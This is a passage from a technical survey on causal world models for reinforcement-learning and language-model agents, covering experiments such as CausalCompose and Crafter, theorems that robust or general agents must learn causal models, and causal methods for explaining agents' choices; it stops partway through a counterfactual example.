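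Random masks did much less damage here than in tic-tac-toe, probably because the robot's features are redundant. An image network spreads information about the red cube over many features, so a random half of them may contain enough of it, whereas only one input encodes the contents of each tic-tac-toe square. Masks can therefore help a network by making it rely on many inputs, as well as by removing misleading ones. An experiment that compares a causal mask only with no mask cannot distinguish these effects.

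### Causal models for language-model agents

In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) tested agents that work through separate modules. A shop assistant, for example, may use one module for payments and another for deliveries. Their method, CausalCompose, looks for actions in one module that are followed by changes in another, and draws arrows between those modules in a graph. Before the agent acts, the method uses the graph to check that the action's prerequisites are met and to predict its effects.

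The tests included household tasks in a text game and customer service for a shop and an airline. The researchers compared CausalCompose with agents that had the true graph, a non-causal world model or no world model. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| World model | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Based on past sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
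| Based on correlations | 35.1 | 43.9 | 21.9 |
| True causal graph | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

The true graph clearly helped in the shop. On the household tasks, agents given the true graph solved one more task out of 134 than agents with no world model. CausalCompose had to discover its graph and still did better than agents given the true one in all three settings, so its advantage must come partly from how it checks actions and uses feedback.

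Presentation mattered a great deal. In a separate customer-service test, highlighting the agent's current goal raised success from 45% to 75% with the true graph and from 45% to 60% with a discovered one, although the graphs had not changed. The researchers report no such test for an agent without a graph, which might also have benefited from the reminder.

CausalCompose also has a weakness in how it decides which arrows to keep. Its formal rule accepts an arrow if a single trial shows the expected response. If coincidence produces such a response in 5% of trials, a false arrow has a 92% chance of being accepted within 50 trials. The theorem about discovering the graph covers only the risk of missing true arrows.

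Song and Cai did not test random graphs. They describe the results they report without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings. They also simulated a system with a hidden confounder. As the confounding grew stronger, the squared error of a model trained on observations rose to 16.3, while that of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.04. The causal model had the advantage of both the graph and the varied data. Testing a model trained on interventions but given no graph would have shown how much of the gap was due to the graph.

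Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the graph and the interventions separately in *Causal-aware Large Language Models*. They used Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe. A language model reads descriptions of the game and suggests causal links, for example from trees to wood or, less plausibly, from trees to stone. The agent then tests these links. For the first, the researchers put trees next to the agent, which chops one and checks whether it has gained any wood. The language model uses the graph, corrected by these tests, to suggest goals to an agent trained with PPO, which earns extra reward when its observations match the goal.

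The score summarises how often the agent unlocked each achievement over a million steps of training:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 18.9 ± 0.5 |
| Without learning a graph | 14.9 ± 0.8 |
| Without interventions to correct the graph | 14.7 ± 0.7 |
| PPO alone | 15.6 ± 1.7 |

With no graph or an untested one, the language model did no better than plain PPO. It helped only after experiments had corrected the graph's links. This is some of the better evidence for an explicit graph, because the whole gain disappeared without it. However, the experiments tested the links in a specially built environment, so the full method also had experience that plain PPO lacked. There was no comparison with a random graph. The agents were trained and scored in the same game, so the result concerns learning speed, not robustness to change.

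### Comparisons that favour the causal agent

The survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues includes its own experiments, which they present as evidence that causal reasoning overcomes basic limitations of reinforcement learning. They used eleven environments, which they had designed or adapted to contain the problems that their methods address, and three to five random seeds. Four of the five studies measured performance. In each of them, the causal agent had something that its rival lacked:

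| Problem | What the causal agent had | What its rival had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading features turn into noise | Only the 4 relevant variables | All 12 variables | Returns of 347 to 500, against 14 to 23 |
| A hidden cause varies between episodes | Memory, trained with the hidden cause as the correct answer | No memory | Average success of 98.7%, against 74.7% |
| A hidden cause affects the records | A proxy for the hidden cause | No proxy | Average reward of 0.71, against 0.43 |
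| The scenery changes in a racing game | Extra training with the new scenery | The same agent without it | Return of −13, against −43 |

In the first study, which tested PPO with core and misleading features, the misleading features directly encoded the best action during training, and the causal agent never saw them. The study lacked a control in which an ordinary agent saw all 12 variables, but with occasional noise in the misleading ones during training. That agent might have learned to ignore the misleading features without being told which they were.

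The survey judges the causal agent in this study by how much of the drop in score between training and test it avoided. This measure doesn't show how well the agent learned the original task. When the pole was three times heavier, the causal agent's score did not drop in the test, but it had scored only 346 in training, compared with 490 for the ordinary agent.

In the second study, a fairer comparison would have used an agent with a memory and the same correct answers to learn from. In three of the four environments, the causal agent beat an agent that was told the hidden cause. The causal agent could not have known more about the hidden cause, so something else, such as chance, must explain these small differences. For the racing game, da Costa Cunha and colleagues list ordinary retraining of the whole network among their comparisons but give no result for it.

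These experiments do show that the extra information was valuable. They don't show that an agent needs causal reasoning to use it.

### Varied training without a graph

Broad training can work very well without a causal graph, although it tends to help most with the kinds of change it includes. In CausalWorld, a benchmark released by Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues in 2020, a simulated robot with three fingers moves blocks into target shapes. The experimenter can change each property of the scene separately, such as a block's mass, size or colour. The standard agents tested on it had no causal graph, and they coped better with changes in properties that had varied during training than with changes in those that had not.

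OpenAI used this approach on a much larger scale in 2019 to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. The simulation varied the size of the cube, friction and many other properties, and widened the ranges as the agent improved. The agent had a memory but no causal graph. It then controlled a real hand, which it had never trained on, and solved 60% of cubes that needed 15 rotations and 20% of the hardest ones. It could also continue when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, although the simulation had not included gloves.

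More recent agents have trained on a wider range of tasks. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) trained on billions of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. It could then solve many new tasks within a few attempts by trying things out and remembering the results. SIMA 2 (2025), which Google DeepMind built on its Gemini language model, can follow instructions in video games that were not part of its training. Like these agents, the language models that did best at repairing systems in ACED-Bench received no causal graph from the researchers.

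These projects show that agents can generalise broadly without an explicit causal graph. But none of them compared its agent with an otherwise identical one that had a graph, so a graph might still have reduced the training required. The agents may also have learned a causal model implicitly.

### When experiments are expensive

Proponents of causal methods reply that few people can collect so much varied data. The Rubik's cube agent needed about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Most clinics have no comparable simulator, and each new patient or robot trial is costly. Chen and colleagues argue in the Causal-ACT paper that collecting data from many real environments is often impractical for robots. They add that domain randomisation takes extra computation and works only if the designers vary the right things.

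Random actions can also be dangerous. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using them uniformly outside simulations without a separate safety system, and regard reducing the number of interventions as a safety issue. Their theory implies that the cost rises steeply with the number of agents. For small discrete problems, they prove that the prediction error is at most

J / √(N · σⁿ) + ε

where N is the amount of data, n the number of agents, J a constant that depends on the size of the problem, and ε the error that remains because the network is imperfect. At σ = 0.25, going from two agents to four makes σⁿ 16 times smaller, so it takes at least 16 times as much data to keep the same guarantee.

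Better-chosen experiments can reduce the amount of data needed. In tic-tac-toe, Ghosh and colleagues calculated how many games it takes to cover the situations that follow a single departure from expert play. A hundred games with 25% random moves contain 87% of these situations, but a hundred fully random games contain only 32%, because random players soon stray too far from expert play. Fully random play needs 49 times as many games to cover 90% of them as play with one random move per game, made at a random point. Too much randomness was also a problem in Giveway, where agents at σ = 0.99 reached only 13% of the situations in which they had to coordinate.

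The case for using a graph when data are scarce is strongest if the graph comes from existing knowledge, as when the clinic's analyst adjusts for severity instead of running new trials. A program that must discover the graph may need nearly the same experiments that would have trained an agent without one. Ghosh and colleagues report that discovered graphs improved as random actions became more common, and were less reliable when based on only 10 to 100 games of tic-tac-toe. They also report that the true graph helped significantly with a million training games, so their evidence for graphs does not come mainly from cases where data were scarce.

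Da Costa Cunha and colleagues accept such limits. They write that causal methods lose much of their advantage when nobody knows the domain well and the data are insufficient to discover its structure. They also say that ordinary reinforcement learning may be enough when an agent will work in the same stable conditions it trained in.

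## Must an agent that adapts to every change have learned a causal model?

An agent trained on enough varied experience can cope with many new environments without being given a causal graph, but it may still have learned a causal model. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that under certain conditions it must have. The proof does not depend on the agent's design or training. It shows how an outsider could work out the causal model of an environment purely from the choices of an agent that adapts to every change in that environment.

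### The theorem

The environment is a set of variables, each with finitely many values, linked by a causal graph that includes all common causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a reward. The environment can change through *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value v with f(v) regardless of the other variables' values. They can set a variable to a fixed value, flip it or add a constant to it. A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions at random, with specified probabilities. Richens and Everitt use these changes because defining them doesn't require knowing the causal graph. By contrast, an intervention that made Y depend on X would create a loop if Y already caused X.

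The theorem has four main conditions:

- The agent knows which change has occurred, but cannot retrain afterwards.
- Its regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, including interventions on variables it does not observe and changes that hide some of its inputs.
- The best policy depends on the environment. The clinic's first drug helps severe and mild cases equally, so "treat everyone" stays best however the mix of patients changes, and an agent following it need not know anything about the mix.
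- The decision does not affect the variables that determine the reward. A weather forecaster meets this condition because forecasts do not change the weather. Most reinforcement learning agents do not meet it.

If π_σ is the agent's policy after the change σ, the second condition requires that for every mixture σ,

E[R | π_σ; σ] ≥ max_π E[R | π; σ] − δ

For almost all tasks that meet the conditions, these policies together determine an approximate causal model. For each variable vᵢ that affects the reward, directly or indirectly, the recovered mechanism P′ satisfies

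|P′(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ) − P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error γ(δ) is zero if the policies are optimal, and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. With an imperfect agent, the recovered graph may lack arrows for weak effects, but it contains no false arrows. The words "almost all" exclude exact coincidences. For example, if X affects only how much Y varies, and the expected reward depends only on the average of Y, changing X never alters the best decision, so the agent's choices contain no information about X.

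Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions from the first day, whatever the treatment, the doctor must know how the diseases and symptoms affect one another.

Conversely, an agent with the exact causal model can calculate the best policy after any of these changes, and for any reward that depends on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most a small ε, the regret grows in proportion to ε. Ceriscioli and Mohan's causal POMDPs use a causal model in this way, for agents that must also infer which change has happened.

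Because the two problems are equivalent, limits on discovering causes are also limits on robustness. If an agent must predict one variable from another using records from a single environment, those records normally fit both causal directions, as with the robot's heater and fan. No learning algorithm can therefore guarantee low regret under all changes to both variables unless it makes further assumptions or receives data from the new environments.

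### How an agent's choices reveal a cause

Suppose an agent guesses the value of Y, which is either 0 or 1, and earns a reward of 1 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. The only other variable is X, which is also binary. Neither the agent nor an experimenter can see X or Y. The experimenter knows the reward rule, can tell the agent about changes to the environment, and sees its guesses. She wants to use this information to find out whether X affects Y.

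She starts with a mixture that sets Y to 1 with probability q, and otherwise sets X to 1 and leaves Y alone. The probability that Y = 1 is then

q + (1 − q) · P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1))

When q is 1, the best guess is clearly 1. If the agent guesses 0 when q is 0, it must switch somewhere in between. An optimal agent switches where both guesses are equally good, which is where the probability above equals 0.5. If it switches at q = 0.2,

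P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.375

The experimenter then repeats the procedure with X set to 0. If the agent now switches at q = 0.375,

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2

Changing X from 0 to 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from 0.2 to 0.375, so X affects Y. If the agent had guessed 1 even at q = 0, the experimenter could have used a mixture that sets Y to 0 instead.

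She can also find out how often X is 1 when nobody interferes, by using a mixture that sets Y to 1 with probability q and otherwise changes nothing. If the agent switches at about q = 0.315, Y is normally 1 with probability 0.27. That probability must be a weighted average of 0.375 and 0.2, so X is 1 in (0.27 − 0.2)/(0.375 − 0.2), or 40%, of cases. The general proof follows the same order, starting with the variables that affect the reward directly and working backwards along the arrows.

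If Y affected X instead, the agent would switch at the same q for both settings of X. The experimenter would learn nothing about X except that it does not affect Y, because X would have no influence on the reward.

If the agent is imperfect, the experimenter's estimates are less precise. With a regret of up to 0.05, the agent may guess either way when the probability that Y = 1 is between 0.475 and 0.525. A switch at 0.2 then shows only that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is between 0.34 and 0.41, and a switch at 0.375 shows only that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is between 0.16 and 0.24. These ranges do not overlap, so the experimenter can still conclude that X affects Y. If the regret could be as high as 0.2, the ranges would be 0.25 to 0.5 and 0.04 to 0.36, which overlap, so the experimenter could not be sure that X affects Y.

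Richens and Everitt tested this procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden binary variables that both affected the reward, with an arrow between them in a random direction. The agents were simulated policies, not trained networks. They made the best decision unless the alternative was within the allowed regret, in which case they chose between the two at random. When the allowed regret was 30% of the original difference in expected reward between the two decisions, the procedure still found the correct graph in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that moderate regret does little to reduce the procedure's accuracy, but only for the smallest possible graph.

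### Agents that change their environment

The theorem assumes that decisions do not affect the environment, which rules out most reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to hold without this assumption, since it mainly simplifies the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved this in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. "Mediation" here means that the action affects the reward through the environment. For example, an agent that controls a sprinkler may earn a reward for wet grass and lose some for using water. Its best choice depends on both the chance of rain and the sprinkler's effect on the grass, so someone inferring a causal model from the agent's choices has to separate the two influences.

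The workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives an algorithm that does this. It assumes that the outsider already knows which variables the action affects directly, what else affects them, and with what probabilities. In the worked example, the agent's action is 0 or 1 and affects a variable B. The agent earns 1 if its action matches another variable, A. The outsider wants to know whether B affects A.

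The algorithm uses changes that set B from outside, which cuts the action's influence on B and turns the problem back into a guessing game. Suppose a mixture sets B to 0 with probability q and otherwise sets A to 1. If the agent switches at q = 5/7, A must then be 0 half of the time. A can be 0 only when the mixture sets B, so P(A = 0 | do(B = 0)) is 0.5 divided by 5/7, or 0.7. A similar mixture that sets B to 1 gives P(A = 0 | do(B = 1)) = 0.1. Because the two probabilities differ, B affects A.

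The algorithm recovers the mechanisms of all the variables that matter for the reward, except those that the action affects directly. This exception is less serious in problems with many steps, where the algorithm can take two neighbouring steps, treat the earlier action as an ordinary variable, and recover its effects one step later. The outsider then needs to know in advance only about effects within a single step. However, this requires the later decision to be the best one for that step's reward, and an agent that plans ahead may choose differently.

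Two steps may also be unrepresentative if the environment's rules change over time. For example, if both steps are days in the rainy season, irrigation makes no difference because the soil is already saturated. The algorithm would conclude that irrigation does not affect soil moisture, which is wrong in the dry season.

Ceriscioli and Mohan also show that the policies of one fully adaptive agent can be enough for an outsider to recover the causal model and use it to calculate the best policies for the rest of the team, even if those agents observe different variables.

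These results concern what is possible in principle. The workshop algorithm needs perfectly optimal policies, and the paper leaves approximately optimal ones to later work. The algorithm's running time includes a term of n³b²ⁿ, where n is the number of variables and b is the largest number of values any of them can take. If the variables are all on/off, going from 10 to 20 variables makes this term about eight million times larger.

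### Many goals instead of many changes

An agent can also be versatile in an environment whose rules never change. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that pursues many different goals in one such environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the full state and can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

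In one example, a maintenance robot can satisfy its goal either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice shows which plan is more likely to succeed. With carefully chosen goals, such choices can be used to estimate probabilities. Suppose the robot has to push a sticky door 100 times, and its first action must commit it to one of two outcomes: the door opens at most k times, or more than k times. If the robot switches from the second outcome to the first when k reaches about 70, a push must open the door about 70% of the time.

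For an action a that leads from state s to state s′ with probability P, the error of the recovered estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal on goals with 51 sub-goals, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. With 5,001 sub-goals, it is within 0.01. An agent that succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent on goals with 101 sub-goals still gives an estimate within 0.1. Long-term competence therefore requires accurate predictions even if the agent often fails.

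An agent can be competent at short-term goals without having learned a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to achieve goals in its next step, its policy places no useful bounds on the environment's transition probabilities. The agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. In their experiments, the models recovered from agents' policies became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences of goals, even when the agents clearly fell short of the standard the theorem assumes.

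The recovered world model contains less causal knowledge than the model in Richens and Everitt's theorem. It gives the effect of each of the agent's own actions in each state, but not the causal relations between variables that change in the same step. Suppose a robot presses a button, and a heater and a fan usually come on together. The robot can use this pattern to achieve any goal without knowing whether the heater triggers the fan or the fan triggers the heater, and we can't tell which from its policy. The robot needs to know only if it must be able to adapt after somebody disconnects one of them.

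In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a similar result under weaker conditions. The agent may choose its actions partly at random, and only its average regret over the test goals has to be low. Nayebi calls such results selection theorems, because good performance on a set of tasks selects for agents with a certain internal structure.

The proof treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose the two sides win with probabilities 0.5 + m and 0.5 − m, and the agent picks the worse side a fraction w of the time. Its regret, as a share of the best possible result, is

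w · 4m/(1 + 2m)

If the odds are 0.75 to 0.25, an agent with a regret of 0.1 picks the worse side 15% of the time. If they are 0.55 to 0.45, it can pick the worse side 55% of the time with the same regret. An agent with low regret therefore only has to tell apart situations that clearly change its chances. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent distinctions that its goals never test.

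Nayebi also shows that even an exact model of transitions does not generally determine counterfactuals. As in the clinic example, counterfactuals also depend on how the background factors link the outcomes of different actions.

### When nobody tells the agent what changed

Richens and Everitt's agent receives a description of every change. The explanatory post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls this unnatural, because a real agent has to work out from its senses what has happened. The assumption does not weaken the theorem, since an agent that can adapt without a description could ignore one. But it leaves open where such an agent stores the information it needs.

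Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that the information must be in its memory. Suppose two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there. An agent that performs nearly optimally in both must be in different memory states when it gets to that point. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the difference between its memories in the two environments is at least 1 − η₁ − η₂. For each environment,

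η = ε / (ρ · γᵗ · g)

where ε is the most reward the agent loses compared with the best policy, ρ the minimum probability of reaching the critical point, t the step at which it arrives, γ the discount factor, and g the cost of a wrong action there. If the agent always gets there, discounting is negligible, a mistake costs 0.5 and the agent loses at most 0.05, both values of η are 0.1. The difference between the memories must then be at least 0.8.

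ForkWorld, a corridor that leads to a fork, illustrates this. The agent can see whether it has to reach the upper or the lower end. In half of the episodes, the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. Nothing in the corridor shows whether they are swapped, so the agent has to try one action at the fork and see where it ends up.

The table gives averages over eight training runs. The last two columns show error rates for predicting the agent's next position at the fork, first for a separate network given the agent's internal state and action, then for a fixed guess. A recurrent network carries a summary of earlier steps forward.

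| Agent | Success rate | Prediction error using internal state | Error of fixed guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 28% | 28% |
| Remembers the last few steps | 88% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 75% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent, sees positions and its own actions | 78% | 28% | 48% |
| No memory, knows whether actions are swapped | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Recurrent, knows whether actions are swapped | 78% | 0% | 52% |

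The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it could have scored by always taking the same action at the fork, because it often stayed there until time ran out. Yamin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from each agent's internal state whether the actions were swapped. When the agents first arrived at the fork, the classifier did no better than chance. On later visits, it was right 97% to 100% of the time for the agents with memory and 50% of the time for the agent without.

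The experiment matches the theorem's general idea more closely than the theorem's exact conditions. The theorem compares the agent with one that knows the environment from the start, which no agent in ForkWorld can match on its first visit to the fork. Poor inference was also not the only reason the recurrent agents failed, since the one that knew whether the actions were swapped still succeeded only 78% of the time.

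An agent's memory can distinguish two environments without containing a full model of either. In ForkWorld, for example, the agent only needs to remember whether the actions are swapped. Yamin and colleagues prove that an outsider can reconstruct the local effects of actions from an agent's memory if that memory is also sufficient to predict rewards for a rich set of additional goals.

### What it means to have learned a model

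Richens and Everitt call the policy of a fully adaptive agent "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, meaning that someone could calculate the model from the agent's choices. The term doesn't describe how the agent makes those choices. In the guessing game, a lookup table with the best guess for every value of q would satisfy the theorem, although it contains no graph and does no reasoning.

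Finding out how a particular network represents its environment requires examining its internal activity, because the theorem alone provides no evidence about this. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for boards outside the training data.

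The premise also contains part of the conclusion. An agent that responds almost perfectly to do(X = 1), do(X = 0) and every mixture of such changes is answering questions about interventions, so we would expect its answers to contain causal information. It is less obvious that a single decision, observed under enough different changes, reveals the mechanisms of variables that neither the agent nor the experimenter can see.

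The theorem gives designers no reason to supply a causal graph. It applies equally to agents that learned everything from experience. Ghosh and colleagues also found that models without a graph could match models with one when both learned from the same data and saw the full state. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training for reward will produce a causal model either. Richens and Everitt write that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn one, but that the agent cannot do so if the training data fit several different models.

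The theorem also uses "robust" in a stronger sense than much of the research on invariance, where it means that performance stays the same after a change. The theorem requires an agent to find nearly the best policy after each change. In the dosing example, the policy that ignores the meter performs the same when meters wear out, and it requires no knowledge of how meters work. But its regret is high when the meters are good, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

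Agents that adapt to fewer changes may have learned much less. If the agent in the guessing game could adapt only to changes to Y, an experimenter could learn from it how often Y is normally 1, but not whether Y depends on X. Richens and Everitt still expect such agents to reveal some causal knowledge, but their theorem does not establish how much.

Existing agents are a long way from meeting the full conditions. An on/off variable allows four local interventions: leaving it alone, flipping it, setting it to 0 and setting it to 1. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, even before counting mixtures of interventions. None of the experiments described so far tested an agent on more than a tiny part of such a set, and many agents, such as the robot that passed a cube from one arm to the other, did much worse after a single change. OpenAI's robot hand coped with a rubber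 glove, but this shows robustness to only one more change. General-purpose language models may come closer, because a user can describe a change to them in words, but responding sensibly to some descriptions does not establish a bound on regret.

The other theorems' conditions are easier to meet. Richens and colleagues' proof requires the agent to be competent only at a limited set of either-or goals, and Nayebi's requires competence only on average. But their conclusions are weaker, because they cover only the effects of the agent's own actions in an environment whose rules stay the same.

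To recover a causal model from an agent, a person must also know the variables and the reward, and be able to test the agent under changes to each variable. Someone who could also observe every variable would have simpler ways to find the causal graph, so the method is more useful when people can change variables that they cannot observe. Richens and Everitt imagine a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a painkiller, where there are two diseases that doctors can cure but not detect. An observer could work out how the diseases affect each other by curing one at a time and watching how the doctor's best choice changes.

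They suggest that the same approach could extract an understandable causal model from any sufficiently capable and robust controller, including one that manages a system its designers do not understand. They demonstrated the approach using simulated policies and two hidden variables.

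## How can a causal model explain an agent's behaviour?

A causal model of an environment shows what an agent's actions do, but it may not show why the agent chose them. In the waiting-room example, the nurses seated all the severe cases in the blue room. A correct model of the clinic would suggest that the agent gave a patient the drug because the case was severe, but the agent could have done so because the patient was in the blue room.

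Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the same mismatch in the video game Pong. Trained agents did no better than random play when the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it play on, although the obvious explanation for a good player's moves is that it follows the ball. The built-in opponent also follows the ball, so the height of its paddle has a correlation of over 99% with the height of the ball. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agents had looked sensible because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. The researchers discovered the problem by training an agent whose policy they could convert into a readable decision tree, which compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

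### Action influence models

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explains an agent's choices with an *action influence model*, a structural causal model in which each arrow belongs to an action. The main example, which has four actions and nine variables, is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies. When the agent builds a supply depot, for instance, the number of depots depends on the number of workers.

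A person draws the causal model's graph. While the agent trains, a regression program fits the model's equations to the agent's stored experience, using each step to update only the equations for the action taken in that step. The agent never uses the graph or the equations.

To answer a "why" question, the program follows the arrows from the action to the variables that bring reward. For example, building a depot leads to more depots, then to more army units, and then to more destroyed enemy units and buildings. For long chains, the program mentions only the immediate effect, the rewards and the variables just before the rewards.

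To answer a "why not" question, the program compares two causal chains. Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and somebody asks why it didn't build barracks. At that moment there are 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units. The program constructs an imaginary state in which building barracks would have been the right choice, and this state has 3 depots. It keeps only the difference between the two cases, 1 depot against 3, and answers that building a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots to destroy more units and buildings.

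The source of the 3 is not entirely clear. Madumal and colleagues call it the optimal number of depots at that point, but their formal definition simulates only the variables that building barracks would affect, which don't include the number of depots. Also, an equation fitted to recorded play predicts how many depots there will be, which is the optimal number only if the agent already plays well.

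The larger problem is that the explanation does not depend on how the policy works. Two agents that built a depot in the same state would get the same explanation from the same model, even if one was reacting to something irrelevant on the screen.

Madumal and colleagues therefore checked whether their models could predict what agents would do. For each equation, a program calculates how much the variable would change, and it predicts the action with the largest change. If the equations predict a rise from 1 depot to 3 but only from 2 barracks to 2.5, the prediction is that the agent will build a depot. This assumes that the agent takes whichever action has the biggest impact. The table gives the accuracy of the best of three types of equation in each environment:

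| Environment | Number of actions | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7% |
| CartPole | 2 | 86.0% |
| Taxi | 6 | 74.2% |
| LunarLander | 4 | 72.1% |
| MountainCar | 3 | 69.7% |
| BipedalWalker | Continuous | 56.9% |

The model cannot properly handle continuous actions, which explains the last result. The other figures are well above random guessing, but the researchers do not compare them with always predicting each agent's most common action. They also tested the explanations on people.

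### Learning the graph from play

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) replace the hand-drawn graph with one learned from recordings of a trained agent. They argue that tying arrows to actions gives trivial explanations in games with many units, for example that attacking units damage the enemy's base, so their arrows connect strategic features instead.

Experts choose the features. For MicroRTS, a small strategy game made for research, these are the numbers of each type of unit on each side, such as friendly workers or enemy barracks. For every ordered pair of features, the method trains a statistical model called BART, which adds up many small decision trees, to predict how the second feature will change. It then estimates the effect of raising the first feature while the others stay the same:

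effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

Here f is the trained model and x stands for the other features. The method rescales numerical features so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. It draws an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimates are all above or all below zero.

The *global graph* summarises these effects over all the recorded games. A *local graph* applies the same trained models to a single moment and labels each arrow with the size of the effect. In one local graph, friendly barracks increased the number of friendly ranged units, which reduced the number of enemy heavy units. The agent then built barracks and a ranged unit, which destroyed an enemy heavy unit.

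The arrows reflect both the rules of the game and how the players behave. An arrow runs from barracks to ranged units because the rules allow barracks to produce them and the agent chooses to do so. If the agent stopped producing them, the arrow would disappear even though the rules had not changed.

Some arrows also depend on the threshold. Under the rules, only barracks can produce heavy units, but a global graph had no arrow from enemy barracks to enemy heavy units at the standard 95% threshold. The arrow appeared only at 90%. At 99%, the graph lost the arrows in both directions between the agent's heavy and ranged units. The researchers had interpreted such a pair of arrows in a local graph as a trade-off in what the agent builds.

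Interpreting the effects as causal requires assuming *conditional ignorability*, meaning that there are no unmeasured confounders. Zhang and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that the features include all the relevant variables. That is doubtful in MicroRTS, because the features count the units but omit their positions. An enemy force near the agent's base might lead the agent to build ranged units and might also kill its workers, so building ranged units could seem to reduce the number of workers. Zhang and colleagues did include elapsed time as a feature, because otherwise events that tend to happen at the same stage of a game could look like causes of one another.

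They tested the local graphs by using them to predict agents' actions. These are the percentages of correct predictions, compared with those of two simple models that had no graph:

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

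CausalXRL did best in three of the four environments, but its advantage may not come from the graph. BART combines many trees, so it would probably beat a single tree even without a graph, and the evaluation didn't test this. The test also included only cases where the graph contained a cause of the action. The clearest gain was in speed, as CausalXRL built its global graphs in at most half a second, while two standard methods based on independence tests took up to 8.7 and 23.2 seconds.

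The researchers describe the graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour and do not claim to recover its internal reasoning. Accurate predictions would not be enough to establish that reasoning. In an ordinary game of Pong, for example, an agent would make almost the same moves whether it followed the ball or the opponent's paddle.

### What the agent expected

An explanation in terms of goals also assumes that the agent expects what the causal model predicts. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) describes a blackjack agent that had learned from a small, fixed set of games. It stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going over 21. A correct model of blackjack contains the true chance, so it could show that stopping was a mistake but not why the agent made it.

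An analyst cannot generally work out what an agent expects from its Q-values. Suppose an agent can take an upper or a lower route, and the best reward on each is 2. The value of the starting point is 2 whichever route the agent expects to take. Yau and colleagues solve this by recording expectations during training. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, their method makes a matching update to a "belief map" H, which stores how often the agent expects to visit each later state and take each action there, with later visits counting for less. The two are consistent if

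Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a; s′, a′) · R(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. For agents that store their values in a table, Yau and colleagues prove that this always holds if both Q and H start at zero. There is no such guarantee for deep networks.

An agent can expect an effect without intending it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an outcome as intended if guaranteeing that same outcome under another action would have made the other action just as good for the agent. Suppose a robot surgeon operates to save a patient, and the patient dies from the operation. The robot did not intend the death, because withholding surgery would not have become just as good for it if the patient were guaranteed to die that way too. By the same test, the StarCraft agent builds depots in order to get a larger army only if another way of getting that army would suit it equally well.

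### What would have happened otherwise

After a failure, people often ask whether a different action would have prevented it. They can answer this with a structural causal model, as in the example of the clinic's untreated patient, by inferring the noise, changing the action and predicting the outcome again. However, models that predict the same results for every experiment can still give different predictions about whether the other action would have prevented the failure.

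Let U be a fair coin toss that nobody sees, with values 0 and 1. The action A is also 0 or 1, and Y = 1 means success. In one model, the action makes no difference:

Y = U

In another, Y is 1 when U and A differ:

Y = U xor A

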